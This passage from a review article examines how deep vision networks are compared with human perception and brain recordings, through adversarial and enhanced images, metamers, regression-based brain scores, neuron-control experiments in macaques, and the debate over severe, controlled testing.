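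That network was the one trained with changes of length up to 3. When the program used it to move images away from their category with a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the program aimed for a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made with the ordinary network had very little effect on people's answers and didn't move them towards the target. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category within the same budget didn't work either.

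Size therefore can't explain the difference. Viewing time doesn't seem to either, since times between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave similar results. A more likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint, meaningless patterns. To change the network's answer, the program then has to make more meaningful changes to the image, such as adding a dog's features.

These results are compatible with those of Veerabadran and colleagues, who found that perturbations made with ordinary networks do influence people's choices. In their task, the original photograph couldn't favour either answer, so even a slight influence could change the choice. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to name what they saw, so the perturbation had to outweigh all the remaining evidence for the original category.

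The method also worked on other starting images. People chose the target category 55% of the time when the program started from assorted internet pictures and 70% of the time when it started from noise, though images made from noise often looked unconvincing for some targets. Gaziv and colleagues corrected all these rates for careless answers, estimating how common those were from trials showing a plain circle or triangle.

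These people may not have been fooled, because "dog" could be the right answer after a change this large to a picture of a frog. It is still surprising how small a change is enough, and that a network can find it without any data from people.

People were still less sensitive than the network. To make the comparison fair, Gaziv and colleagues used a second robust network, trained in the same way from different starting weights. The program had no direct access to this network's gradients, just as it has none to a person's. Images typically had to be changed about twice as much to disrupt people's answers as often as this network's.

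Shifting people's answers to the intended category also doesn't show that a network's category boundaries match theirs. A large enough change towards "dog" can produce an image that both the network and people call a dog, even if they disagree about where the category begins. Reznik and colleagues searched for such disagreements between four robust networks, and each network agreed with people only about half the time on the images made to target it.

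### Making pictures easier to recognise

The same method can also help people choose the correct answer. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robust ResNet50 to alter animal photographs to raise the network's score for the correct category. They showed the images to 62 people for 17 milliseconds, with 16 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% with an alteration budget of 20, and improved most on pictures that the network scored as difficult. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more.

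Talbot and colleagues then tried to teach people unfamiliar categories. Beginners learned to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous tissue from the colon. They had 128 practice trials with feedback, then a test on 40 ordinary, unaltered images. For some groups, the practice images began with strong enhancement, which the program halved after each block of 16 trials. Other groups saw only images that the network scored as easy at first, with harder ones added gradually. The full method combined both. In two of the tasks, Talbot and colleagues also tested each part alone and in shuffled order:

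| Practice images | Test score, moths | Test score, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, fading over time | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy first, then harder | 49% | 44% |
| Same selection, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Both methods combined | 60% | 47% |

Chance was 25% in both tasks. The combined method also shortened practice time by 20% to 23% in all three tasks, though everyone did the same number of trials.

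The test images were unaltered, so people who practised on enhanced pictures had learned something that also applies to real ones. This is good evidence that the network exaggerates features that people can use, such as the spots on a moth's wings. But choosing easy photographs worked about as well as altering them, and combining the methods didn't make people significantly more accurate than the best single method did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from clear examples, whether or not a program has changed them.

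Enhancement can also mislead learners. With large budgets, harmless moles all began to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which made the contrast with melanoma clearer but hid how varied real moles are. Most of the skin photographs showed pale skin, so the enhanced images could teach people to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin. Talbot and colleagues say both problems need thorough study before anyone uses the method to train doctors.

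### Images on which people disagree

The work described so far ignores differences in what people see. Wei and colleagues studied these differences using images near the boundaries between a network's categories. They made some digits that two classifiers label differently and others to which one classifier gives two labels with equal probability. To keep the images legible, they used a network trained on people's answers to the question "Is this image a digit?" After excluding careless participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images.

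In almost 80% of cases, people shown Wei and colleagues' images mostly chose one or both of the two intended digits. The researchers counted an image as a success if those digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. The success rate was more than 35% for pairs such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, but less than 3% for 7 and 8.

The standard for success is weak. Each image received about six answers on average, so one person giving the second digit was enough. That person may have seen that digit or pressed the wrong key.

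The classifiers also needed human data before they could predict which images would divide people. For each image, Wei and colleagues measured how evenly people's answers were spread and how evenly a classifier's probabilities were. For a small version of VGG, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08 before further training on people's answers and 0.74 afterwards.

Training on everyone's answers raised prediction accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Training a separate copy on each person's answers added about 5 more, and improved accuracy for 241 of the 246 people. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people rather than slips.

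To test this directly, Wei and colleagues brought 18 new people into the laboratory and fitted a network to each person's answers to about 500 images. For each of 18 pairs of people, they then made about 180 images that the two people's networks classified as different digits. Compared with the first set of images, the two people split between those digits about 3 percentage points more often, and when they split, each person's answer matched their own network's about 12 points more often. The individual networks therefore did little to make two people disagree, but they were noticeably better at predicting who would see which digit. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the same approach to facial expressions.

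### Moving people, and moving them as predicted

An image can change people's answers in ways the network doesn't predict. Suppose 100 people all recognise a photograph of a dog, and a network predicts that a certain perturbation will make 80 of them answer "cat". If 40 people stop answering "dog" but spread evenly over eight other categories, including "cat", only 5 give the predicted answer. If all 40 switch to "cat", they give the predicted answer, but there are half as many of them as predicted.

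The higher error rates that Elsayed and colleagues found show only that perturbations change people's answers. To test whether people's answers shift in the same direction as a network's, a task must rule out confusion alone as a cause of the predicted answer. Three tasks do this: Elsayed and colleagues' trials in which both available answers were wrong, Veerabadran and colleagues' paired images, and Gaziv and colleagues' nine-way choices. In all three, people's answers tended to shift in the same direction as the networks'. People's guesses about fooling images are harder to interpret, because their agreement with the networks depends so much on which other labels they can choose.

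No network has yet produced images that change people's answers as much as it predicts. Ordinary networks greatly overestimate how much faint changes to an image affect people, and robust networks come much closer. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people need about twice as large a change as a robust network does, but their estimate compares how often each abandons the original category. A network could match people on that measure and still fail to predict which category they choose instead.

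## Do similarity scores from natural images lead to the same verdict?

Most comparisons between networks and biological vision use photographs rather than synthesised images. Researchers show people or animals a large set of photographs, record their judgements or brain activity, and score each network by how well it matches the data. Many networks score about equally well, including some that differ clearly when tested with synthesised images.

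### Two ways to score a match

One kind of score comes from *regression*, which predicts a brain response from a network's responses. Suppose an electrode in the visual cortex records a response $r_i$ to photograph $x_i$, and $f(x_i)$ is the list of responses at one stage of the network. The program looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(r_i - w^\top f(x_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

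The first term adds up the squared errors of the predictions. The second discourages large weights, which might fit noise in the recordings. This method is called *ridge regression*. Researchers then use the weights to predict the responses to photographs not used in the fitting, and the score is usually the share of the variation in those responses that the predictions account for. A network with its fitted weights is an *encoding model*. In people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and fit separate weights for each voxel.

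The other kind of score compares distances between images. For every pair of photographs, the program computes how far apart the network's responses are and enters the result in a table, the *dissimilarity matrix*:

$$D_{ij} = \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert$$

Representational similarity analysis builds a second matrix from brain responses, or from people's judgements of how different the photographs are, and correlates it with the first. It doesn't have to pair particular units with particular neurons, and in its basic form it fits no weights.

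### What fitting can hide

Suppose two networks each have one unit that responds to size and one that responds to colour. They respond to three pictures of balls as follows:

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Small red ball | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Large red ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Small green ball | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) |

In network A, the two red balls are 1 apart and the two small balls are 2 apart, so the green ball is the odd one out. In network B, the two small balls are only 0.2 apart, so the large ball is the odd one out. The two networks' dissimilarity matrices differ clearly.

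Suppose a neuron's responses to the three pictures are 0, 1 and 2. Regression can predict them perfectly from network A with the weights (1, 1), and from network B with the weights (1, 10). Unless the penalty on large weights is strong, both networks get almost the same score, because the fitted weights make up for the difference between them.

It is reasonable to let the regression amplify a weak signal, because Network B does carry the information about colour and a later brain area could amplify it in the same way. But the regression score does not show that the two networks make opposite predictions about which ball people will pick out.

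Dissimilarity matrices avoid the problem only if nothing is fitted, and researchers often reweight a network's features before computing the matrix. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine networks with fMRI responses to 62 pictures of objects, recorded in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the IT dissimilarity matrix well, despite their different designs.

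### Brain scores and metamers

If brain scores and metamer tests measured the same thing, the networks with the best brain scores would also have the most recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues checked this for 26 visual networks, using Brain-Score's mostly regression-based tests for brain areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. For each network and area, they chose the stage that best matched the area in separate data, then compared that stage's brain score with how well people recognised its metamers.

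The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none of the four was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Measurement noise doesn't explain this, because both scores were reliable enough to allow a correlation of 0.92 for IT.

With only 26 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to pass a test corrected for four comparisons, so a moderate relationship may well exist without passing it. But even a correlation of 0.5 would account for only a quarter of the variation in metamer recognition, so a good brain score can't replace the metamer test. One reason is that metamer recognition varied widely even though the brain scores were all fairly similar. In hearing, tests of 17 speech networks against fMRI data gave much the same result, although the correlation in one speech region was 0.58, against a ceiling of 0.78.

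### When the best-fitting network is the wrong one

Nobody knows which network, if any, works like the brain, so a real experiment can't show how often these scores identify the right one. Avitan and Golan therefore simulated the odd-one-out task, using networks in place of people.

They began with 4.5 million real judgements about photographs of 1,854 objects. If $X$ is a table of a network's responses with one row for each photograph, the fitted similarities between photographs are

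$$S = (XW)(XW)^\top$$

Here $W$ is the linear map that the program adjusts to suit the judgements. In the example of the balls, it could multiply network B's colour response by 10 and so turn B's representation into A's. For a stage with 2,000 units, $W$ contains 4 million adjustable numbers. The probability that a person picks photograph $a$ from a set of three depends on how similar the other two are:

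$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0 and $T$ is 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A larger $T$ makes the answers more random. Avitan and Golan set $T$ separately for each network so that the simulated answers were as variable as human ones.

After fitting, several of the 20 networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real judgements, and none was significantly better than all the others. Avitan and Golan then simulated experiments in which one fitted network generated the answers. They fitted all 20 networks afresh to those answers and tested them on photographs left out of the fitting, running 600 simulations for each amount of data. With a few thousand judgements, the network that had generated the answers came first less than 20% of the time, where chance is 5%. With 100,000 judgements, which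 is a large experiment, it came first less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it came first less than 80% of the time.

The mistakes tended to favour one network, a ResNet50 trained to match pictures with captions, which repeatedly fit other networks' answers best. Differences in the number of adjustable weights didn't cause the mistakes, since the results were no better when every network had a map of the same size. Avitan and Golan also tried an easier task with a larger set of 30 networks, identifying only whether the network behind the answers had learned from labels, from images alone or from images paired with text. The best-fitting network was of the right type 73.7% of the time.

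Fitting moved every network's pattern of distances towards that of a model built directly from human judgements. The networks it changed most were the hardest to identify afterwards. Their simulated answers depended heavily on the fitted map, and other networks could often predict those answers better than the network that had produced them. Restricting the map made the right network easier to identify but made the predictions less accurate, so a researcher who chooses the most accurate method will tend to choose the one worst at telling networks apart.

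The simulation covers only this one task. Avitan and Golan say that it can't show how severe the problem is for brain recordings, which contain many continuous measurements instead of single choices. The simulation was also easier than a real experiment, because the right network was always among the 20 candidates, and the human visual system would not be. Avitan and Golan suggest, among other remedies, using images on which the networks disagree.

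### Equal scores, unequal stability

Fitting might do the opposite, by picking out the features that a network shares with the brain and giving less weight to the rest. Encoding models with equal scores would then be very similar. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested this in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*. They fitted 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet50 to fMRI data from four people who had all seen the same 1,000 photographs. The data came from brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies or places. All the encoding models predicted responses about equally well.

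McNeal and Ratan Murty then used gradients to find the faint changes to a photograph that would most shift each model's predicted response. A pilot experiment suggested that people couldn't see changes of this size. For one standard network, such a change to a picture of a face pushed the face area's predicted response far outside its normal range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had little or no effect. The robust networks were much more stable. Changes computed for one standard model also tended not to work on others, so the models had reached similar scores by relying on different features.

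McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the altered photographs. They assume that the alterations would hardly change the brain's response. This is plausible for invisible patterns but not certain, because very faint perturbations slightly biased people's choices in the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues. McNeal and Ratan Murty's results show that encoding models with equal scores can be very different, but finding out which model is right requires recording brain responses to the synthesised images.

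### Controlling neurons in monkeys

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from parts of the IT cortex that respond to faces in two macaque monkeys. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet50 to the responses to 800 photographs. At many recording sites, the two models predicted the responses to new photographs almost equally well.

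The researchers chose the five most reliable sites and ten starting photographs. From each photograph, the program made a series of 11 images for each model, which should move the site's response in even steps from below its original level to above it. The monkey saw these images the next day. If a model had captured what the neurons respond to, their firing should have risen steadily along the series. The table shows the average correlation between the intended and the actual responses:

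| | Standard ResNet50 | Robust ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

They also made controversial images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' actual firing. Judging by the images, this may be because the robust model mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed local texture such as hair and fur.

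A correlation measures whether the responses rise in the right order, but not whether they reach the intended level. A neuron whose firing rose by only a tenth of the predicted amount could still give a correlation near 1 if its responses weren't too noisy. The comparison also covers only five sites in each monkey and one network design.

A larger experiment addresses the second of these limits. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, recorded from areas V3, V4 and IT in five macaques and built encoding models from ten networks. All but AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but the images made from them looked very different. Images made from adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and the vision transformer changed the neurons' firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The advantage of robust networks is therefore not limited to ResNet50.

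Similar methods work in people, though the measurements are coarser. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes synthesising images to activate five areas of the human brain, then checking their effect with fMRI. The images for a face-responsive area contained recognisable parts of faces, and the synthesised images had consistent effects across people.

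### Why a good predictor can fail at control

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026) traces the gap to how regression learns its weights. Photographs vary a lot in coarse structure but very little in their finest detail. If a feature hardly varies across the photographs, a wrong weight on it hardly affects the predictions, so the data do little to correct the weight. Synthesis then changes the image in the direction of the weights, so a large wrong weight pushes the image in the wrong direction.

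A hypothetical neuron shows how much a model's ability to predict responses can differ from its ability to control them. The neuron's response equals a coarse feature $x_1$ plus some noise, and it ignores a fine feature $x_2$. Across photographs, $x_1$ typically varies by 1 and $x_2$ by only 0.01, and the noise is typically 1. With 400 photographs and no penalty on large weights, the typical error is 0.05 in the weight for $x_1$ but 5 in the weight for $x_2$. So the program might easily fit weights of (1, 5) when the right ones are (1, 0).

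For an ordinary photograph, the wrong weight shifts the prediction by only about 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The model still captures more than 99% of the variation that the image causes in the neuron's response.

Now the program synthesises an image that should raise the response by 1. The smallest change to the features that does this, according to the model, follows the direction (1, 5). It raises $x_1$ by 0.04 and $x_2$ by 0.19:

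$$1 \times 0.04 + 5 \times 0.19 \approx 1$$

The real neuron responds only to the 0.04, which is too small to detect above the noise. $x_2$ has moved 19 times as far as it typically varies in photographs, so the image contains an unnatural amount of fine detail. In the monkey experiments, too, models that failed at control tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons.

The example also explains why some models that can't control neurons with their own images can still predict which of another model's images will. If the other model raises $x_1$ by 1 and leaves $x_2$ alone, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 1, because its wrong weight is on $x_2$, which hasn't changed.

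According to the theory, the errors depend on the number of photographs, the number of features and the amount of noise, so using more photographs should reduce them. With 10,000 photographs instead of 400, the typical error in the second weight falls from 5 to 1. For a model with the weights (1, 1), half of the predicted rise would then be real. Experiments on this scale are possible. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used 10,000 to 11,000 photographs to fit a robust ResNet50 to groups of neurons in the IT cortex.

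Robust networks may do better because adversarial training makes their responses less sensitive to faint, fine patterns. The program then can't easily push a feature such as $x_2$ so far beyond its natural range, and a wrong weight does less harm. However, the theory is deliberately simple and linear, while the features of a deep network don't change linearly with the pixels. The theory explains how such a gap can arise, but it doesn't establish that this mechanism accounts for the whole gap between 0.470 and 0.855.

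If the theory is right, a failure of control is evidence against the encoding model as a whole, but not always against the network. In the example, the network contains exactly the feature that drives the neuron, and control fails because of the weight that regression gave to another feature. A better fitting method could let the same network control the neuron well.

### The case for photographs

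Human vision developed to deal with natural scenes, so a model that fails on them is a poor model of vision, however well it does on strange images. Scores from natural images are also much of the reason researchers took deep networks seriously as models of the brain. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* notes that early network layers tend to predict earlier visual areas, and later layers tend to predict later ones. The scores can still rule out weak candidates, as they did with AlexNet in the recordings from five macaques, and reveal unwelcome trends, such as the one Linsley and colleagues found on three benchmarks.

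Synthesised images can also favour the wrong model if researchers use no other test. Suppose a neuron adds up two features that vary equally across photographs, and a model contains only the first. Researchers could use the model to control the neuron perfectly by changing the first feature and leaving the second alone, so the model would get a perfect score on a control test. But it would account for only half of the variation in the neuron's responses to photographs, which an ordinary regression score would show. Similarly, the model that did best on controversial images of handwritten digits did poorly on ordinary ones. Feather and colleagues also regard the traditional scores as essential, though not sufficient.

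A control score also depends on which images a model produces, and a model that makes poor images may still predict responses to other models' images well. Researchers could allow for this by pooling images made from several networks, adding ordinary photographs, and testing every encoding model's predictions on all of them. The faulty model in the earlier example would then do badly on its own images but well on the rest, which describes it better than either its near-perfect score on photographs or its failure at control.

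## What does a passed or failed test show about inner representations?

A network can contain exactly the feature that drives a neuron and still fail to control that neuron because the fitted weights are wrong. Tests on people leave similar room for doubt. They compare answers, but researchers usually want to know about representations, and inferring representations from answers requires several assumptions.

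### From answers to representations

The metamer test gives the clearest version of the argument. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a particular stage of a network keeps everything people use to name an object. When people can't recognise the stage's metamers, the argument against $H$ runs as follows:

1. If $H$ is true, people give the same name to any two images that produce the same responses at that stage.
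2. A photograph of a bear and its metamer produce the same responses at that stage.
3. People call the photograph a bear, but they don't call the metamer a bear.
4. Therefore $H$ is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone defending the network has to dispute a premise. People sometimes give different answers to the same image, so in practice the first premise has to hold for averages over many answers. The second is only approximately true, because synthesis never matches the responses perfectly. The third depends on people's attention and on the viewing conditions, so it matters that participants recognised ordinary photographs shown just as briefly.

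If the premises hold, the network cannot be a full account of how people name objects, but its features may still exist in the brain. For example, a model of colour vision with only two of the eye's three cone types would fail a colour-matching test, because it would treat some lights as identical that most people see as different. Yet both of its cone types are in the eye, as the model describes them. The model fails because it leaves out the third type, and a network whose metamers look like static may also fail because of something it leaves out.

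A failure is also evidence against only the particular trained network that failed. Reznik and colleagues had a single trained copy of each network, so they could not tell whether a peculiarity came from the network's design or was specific to that copy. Copies of the same design differ partly because they start from different random weights.

If $H$ is true, people should recognise the metamers, but they may also recognise them for other reasons. How strongly a pass supports $H$ therefore depends on how likely a pass would be if $H$ were false. Suppose $H$ starts with a probability of 50%, and a pass occurs 95% of the time when $H$ is true. At an early stage, where metamers look almost like the photographs, a pass might occur 90% of the time even if $H$ is false. A pass then raises the probability of $H$ only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If a pass would occur only 10% of the time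 when $H$ is false, it raises the probability to about 90%.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test *severe* if it would probably expose a false claim. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a post on her blog Error Statistics, gives a minimum requirement: data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of revealing the claim's flaws.

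### A system that passes and recognises nothing

A program can pass a metamer test without representing what an image shows. If a program simply copies its input from stage to stage, the only image that produces the same responses as a photograph is the photograph itself, so people recognise all of the program's metamers. But its responses to a bear seen from the front and the same bear seen from the side differ as much as the two pictures do.

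The metamer test misses this because it checks only whether images that a network treats as equivalent are also equivalent to people. It doesn't check whether the network ignores what people ignore. Tests of accuracy and robustness look for the opposite error, where the network gives different answers to images that people treat alike. The copying program can't take those tests until someone adds a way to get a label out of it.

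Ideally, experimenters would also run the metamer test in reverse by synthesising images that one person's visual system can't tell apart and feeding them to the network. This is fairly easy for colour, because scientists know how the three cones respond. Doing the same for object recognition would require access to the brain's responses and a way to search for images that reproduce them.

A network that does classify images could also do better on the test by copying its input. Suppose an engineer adds a connection that carries a small, unaltered copy of the picture to the last stage before the category scores, and gives it a weight of zero in those scores. The network's labels, accuracy and weaknesses stay the same. But a metamer made at that stage now has to match the small picture as well, so people will probably recognise it. The copy stops helping only if the experimenter makes metamers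 from the category scores, which it doesn't affect. Recognisable metamers from an intermediate stage therefore show that the information is present there, but not that the network uses it to recognise anything.

### The same answers from different codes

A disagreement over labels may have nothing to do with what a network represents. Suppose two numbers describe every picture. The outline $a$ is 1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, and the skin $b$ is 1 for fur and −1 for elephant skin. Network A has one unit for each number and labels a picture "cat" if a weighted sum of the two is positive. Its weights are (0, 1), so it labels pictures by skin alone, whereas people go by outline.

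The network agrees with people about ordinary photographs, such as a cat at (1, 1) or an elephant at (−1, −1), where the first number is for shape and the second for texture. A cat's outline filled with elephant skin is (1, −1), which people call a cat and the network calls an elephant. Changing the weights to (1, 0) makes the network agree with people about every picture without changing its representation, so the mismatch was in the *readout*, the final step that turns responses into an answer.

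Agreement can be just as misleading. Network B has two units that respond to $a + b$ and $a - b$. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), its sum is

$$0.5\,(a + b) + 0.5\,(a - b) = a$$

Network B therefore gives every image, synthesised or not, the same label as the corrected network A. Their metamers are also the same, because the sum and difference determine both numbers. The distances between pictures agree too, apart from a constant factor of $\sqrt{2}$. But only network A has a unit that responds to outline alone. If the brain used one of these codes, an experimenter would have to record from individual neurons to find out which.

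Whether this matters depends on what "shared representation" means. If it means that a network and the brain keep the same information and treat the same pictures as similar, networks A and B share a representation, and people's behaviour can provide evidence for it. If it means that single units respond to the same things as single neurons, people's behaviour can't settle the question.

The metamer test examines the representation more directly than comparing labels does. Network C has only the unit for skin, so it responds identically to a cat and a furry elephant, which people name differently. Changing the readout can't fix this, because any readout would receive the same number for both pictures. A metamer test on the original network A would have shown that it keeps the outline, even though its labels don't depend on it.

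The result is less clear if the responses are only nearly the same. Suppose network C also had a unit that responded to outline very weakly, at $0.001a$. The cat and the furry elephant would differ by 0.002 in that unit, which is small enough to pass any reasonable check of the match. Yet a readout that multiplied this response by 1,000 would recover the outline. The later layers of the tested networks evidently do not do this, because Feather and colleagues discarded any metamer whose label changed. Some other readout still might, although noise in a brain would probably swamp such a faint signal.

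### Performance and competence

People who know a language well still make mistakes with long sentences because they lose track or get tired. Linguists therefore distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to vision in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. People and machines may give different answers because of their eyes, the task or the available responses, even if they represent the image in much the same way.

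Firestone recommends giving machines some human limitations, giving people some machine limitations, and adapting the task to each. Researchers had already tried the first by blurring networks' input images the way the eye does, and the second by making people choose from a list of labels.

A classifier may label static as an object only because it has no "nothing" option. People can also fail to show an ability they have. With enough practice, they might learn which patches of static a network labels as bears. This would show that their eyes and brains register the differences between the patches, but not that they had been seeing bears all along.

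But the distinction can be used to excuse almost any failure. The copying program keeps all the information needed to recognise a bear, so with a sufficiently powerful readout it would count as competent. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only a simple readout. For example, Feather and colleagues added linear classifiers, which only weight and add up responses, to their self-supervised networks. A feature that such a classifier can use is available fairly directly. If extracting the feature takes another deep network, it's hard to say which of the two networks does the recognising.

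### Searching for weaknesses in networks and in people

An experimenter can use a network's gradients to find its most peculiar weaknesses, or at least test it on thousands of images, but can't do this with a person. Reznik and colleagues credit Kriegeskorte with suggesting in 2015 that biological visual systems may have peculiar weaknesses of their own that stay hidden for this reason.

Suppose two people and a network each misread a different set of strange images but agree on all other images. The experimenter finds the network's set and shows it to both people. They agree with each other and disagree with the network, so the network appears to be the odd one out. If the experimenter could find the first person's set instead, the second person would agree with the network, and the first person would appear to be the odd one out.

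Feather and colleagues concede that if people also have idiosyncratic invariances, the results might reflect something common to all systems that recognise objects rather than a difference between people and networks. Their main reply is that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made networks less idiosyncratic. This is a fair point against the idea that such invariances are inevitable, but it doesn't show that the human visual system lacks them. The worry is harder to dismiss because they also found that other networks mostly fail to recognise an ordinary network's metamers, which shows that one system's metamers can be unrecognisable even to a similar system.

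Reznik and colleagues have a better reply, because they compare people with networks that the images were not made to target. In the imaginary case, the answers of a second network that played no part in making the images would match the two people's answers as closely as those match each other. In the actual experiment, all 17 such networks predicted people's answers less accurately than other people did, and they would be very unusual if treated as extra participants. Reznik and colleagues also ruled out the simplest form of unfairness with a simulation, which showed that a network whose boundaries matched people's could have scored well even on images made to target it.

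This reply doesn't make the comparison completely fair. The 17 networks were trained on the same kind of photographs, with the same general method, as the four targeted ones, and may share some of their weaknesses. Shared mistakes can't fully explain the result, because Reznik and colleagues left out five networks closely related to the targeted ones, and the 17 agreed with one another no more than with people. But the images still came from a search based on disagreements between networks, and a search based on disagreements between people might produce images on which people agree with one another much less.

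Wei and colleagues came closest to such a search when they tried to make digits that two particular people would disagree about, but the digits made them disagree only slightly more often. Either people have few peculiarities of this kind, or a network fitted to about 500 answers is too crude to find them.

### Do strange images reveal how networks process ordinary ones?

Vision scientists have long used artificial stimuli to learn about everyday vision. Colour-matching experiments use mixtures of lights that nobody meets outside a laboratory, and they reveal the cones that people use to look at grass and sky. The inference works because the same three types of cone respond to every light. It isn't obvious that a deep network uses the same units and connections to process a photograph and synthesised static.

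Robert Geirhos, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed how badly this assumption can fail in *Don't trust your eyes*. They studied *feature visualisations*, the images produced by activation maximisation to show what a unit responds to. They altered networks so that the visualisations showed arbitrary pictures, while the networks went on treating ordinary photographs as before. In simplified form, the response of an altered unit is

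$$u(x) = n(x)\, f(x) + \big(1 - n(x)\big)\, g(x)$$

Here $f$ is the unit's normal response and $g$ is a response to something unrelated. The term $n(x)$ comes from a small added circuit that gives 1 for natural images and 0 for the kind of image that appears during synthesis. If $f$ detects faces and $g$ detects stripes, the unit responds to faces in every photograph. But in a search that starts from noise, only $g$ is active, so the search ends with a picture of stripes. Someone looking at it would wrongly conclude that the unit detects stripes.

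Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for developing a circuit that deceives researchers. However, Geirhos and colleagues also found that unaltered networks process visualisations very differently from natural images, so the problem also occurs without sabotage.

The trick would affect a metamer test too. Suppose every unit at a stage had such a circuit, and every $f$ matched human vision perfectly. A search from noise could still find static that, because of the $g$ terms, produced the same responses as a photograph of a bear. People wouldn't recognise the static as a bear, so it would be right to reject the network as a full account of human vision, but wrong to infer that the network processes photographs of bears in an inhuman way.

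This objection applies less to some of the other tests. An eigendistortion or a faint perturbation stays close to a photograph, so a circuit like $n$ would have to react to a very small change. Images from a generator at least contain object-like forms, and people classified the ones in the study by Reznik and colleagues fairly consistently. The further an image is from the training photographs, the less a failure on it reveals about how the network handles those photographs.

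Psychologists have had a similar argument about Centaur, a language model designed to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. In a comment on Error Statistics, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers says that Centaur beat existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, but that it could often repeat 256 digits correctly in a memory test where people manage about seven. Bowers and co-authors sent this result to *Nature*, which had published the model. He says the editor declined it partly because the model's makers didn't expect it to match people "in extreme situations". Bowers answers that limited short-term memory is hardly an extreme thing to ask of a model of human memory. His answer seems right for digits, since people do take such tests. Static is harder to judge, because people rarely need to name it, yet recognising that it shows nothing is part of ordinary seeing.

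### The dispute over severe tests

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers call deep networks the best models of human vision based on the wrong experiments. Most of the evidence comes from what they call prediction-based experiments, in which researchers show many photographs that vary in many ways at once and give each network an overall score. In a controlled experiment, a researcher instead changes one property, such as texture, to test a hypothesis about its effect.

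Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although their internal workings have nothing in common. Networks can also succeed by relying on irrelevant features. When experimenters added a single coloured pixel to each photograph in a position that depended on its category, networks learned to use the pixel instead of the object, even when people could barely see the pixel.

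A network that classifies images by the position of a patch of pixels can still get a good brain score. In one simulation, each category had a patch in its own position. Suppose neurons in a monkey's IT cortex respond similarly to cars and planes but differently to fruit. If the experimenter puts the patches for cars and planes close together and the patch for fruit far away, the network may have a dissimilarity matrix much like the monkey's. Bowers and colleagues report that, with some arrangements, the match was as good as that of networks trained on ImageNet and then on unaltered photographs. The neurons and the network had similar patterns of distances for entirely different reasons.

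Error Statistics describes a controlled experiment that exposes this kind of mismatch. People and networks learned to classify objects made of several parts, where the arrangement of the parts determined the category. Both did well, but when the experimenters swapped the parts' positions, putting the upper part below, people changed their answers and the networks did not. The networks had learned which parts went with which category and ignored how they fitted together.

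Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision. They want researchers to keep working on networks, but to build ones that account for the results of controlled experiments. They also complain that scoring models on photographs excludes theories that can't take a photograph as input. One such theory, recognition by components, explains how people recognise objects from simple parts and their arrangement, and accounts for many experimental results.

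DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, who include several of the scientists behind Brain-Score, reply in *Let's move forward* (2023) that this criticism comes without a better model. They insist that a theory of vision must be able to start from an image. They think separate models for separate illusions will never add up to a theory of seeing, because each covers only a tiny fraction of possible images. They propose to settle the argument by turning the experiments that Bowers and colleagues cite into public benchmarks.

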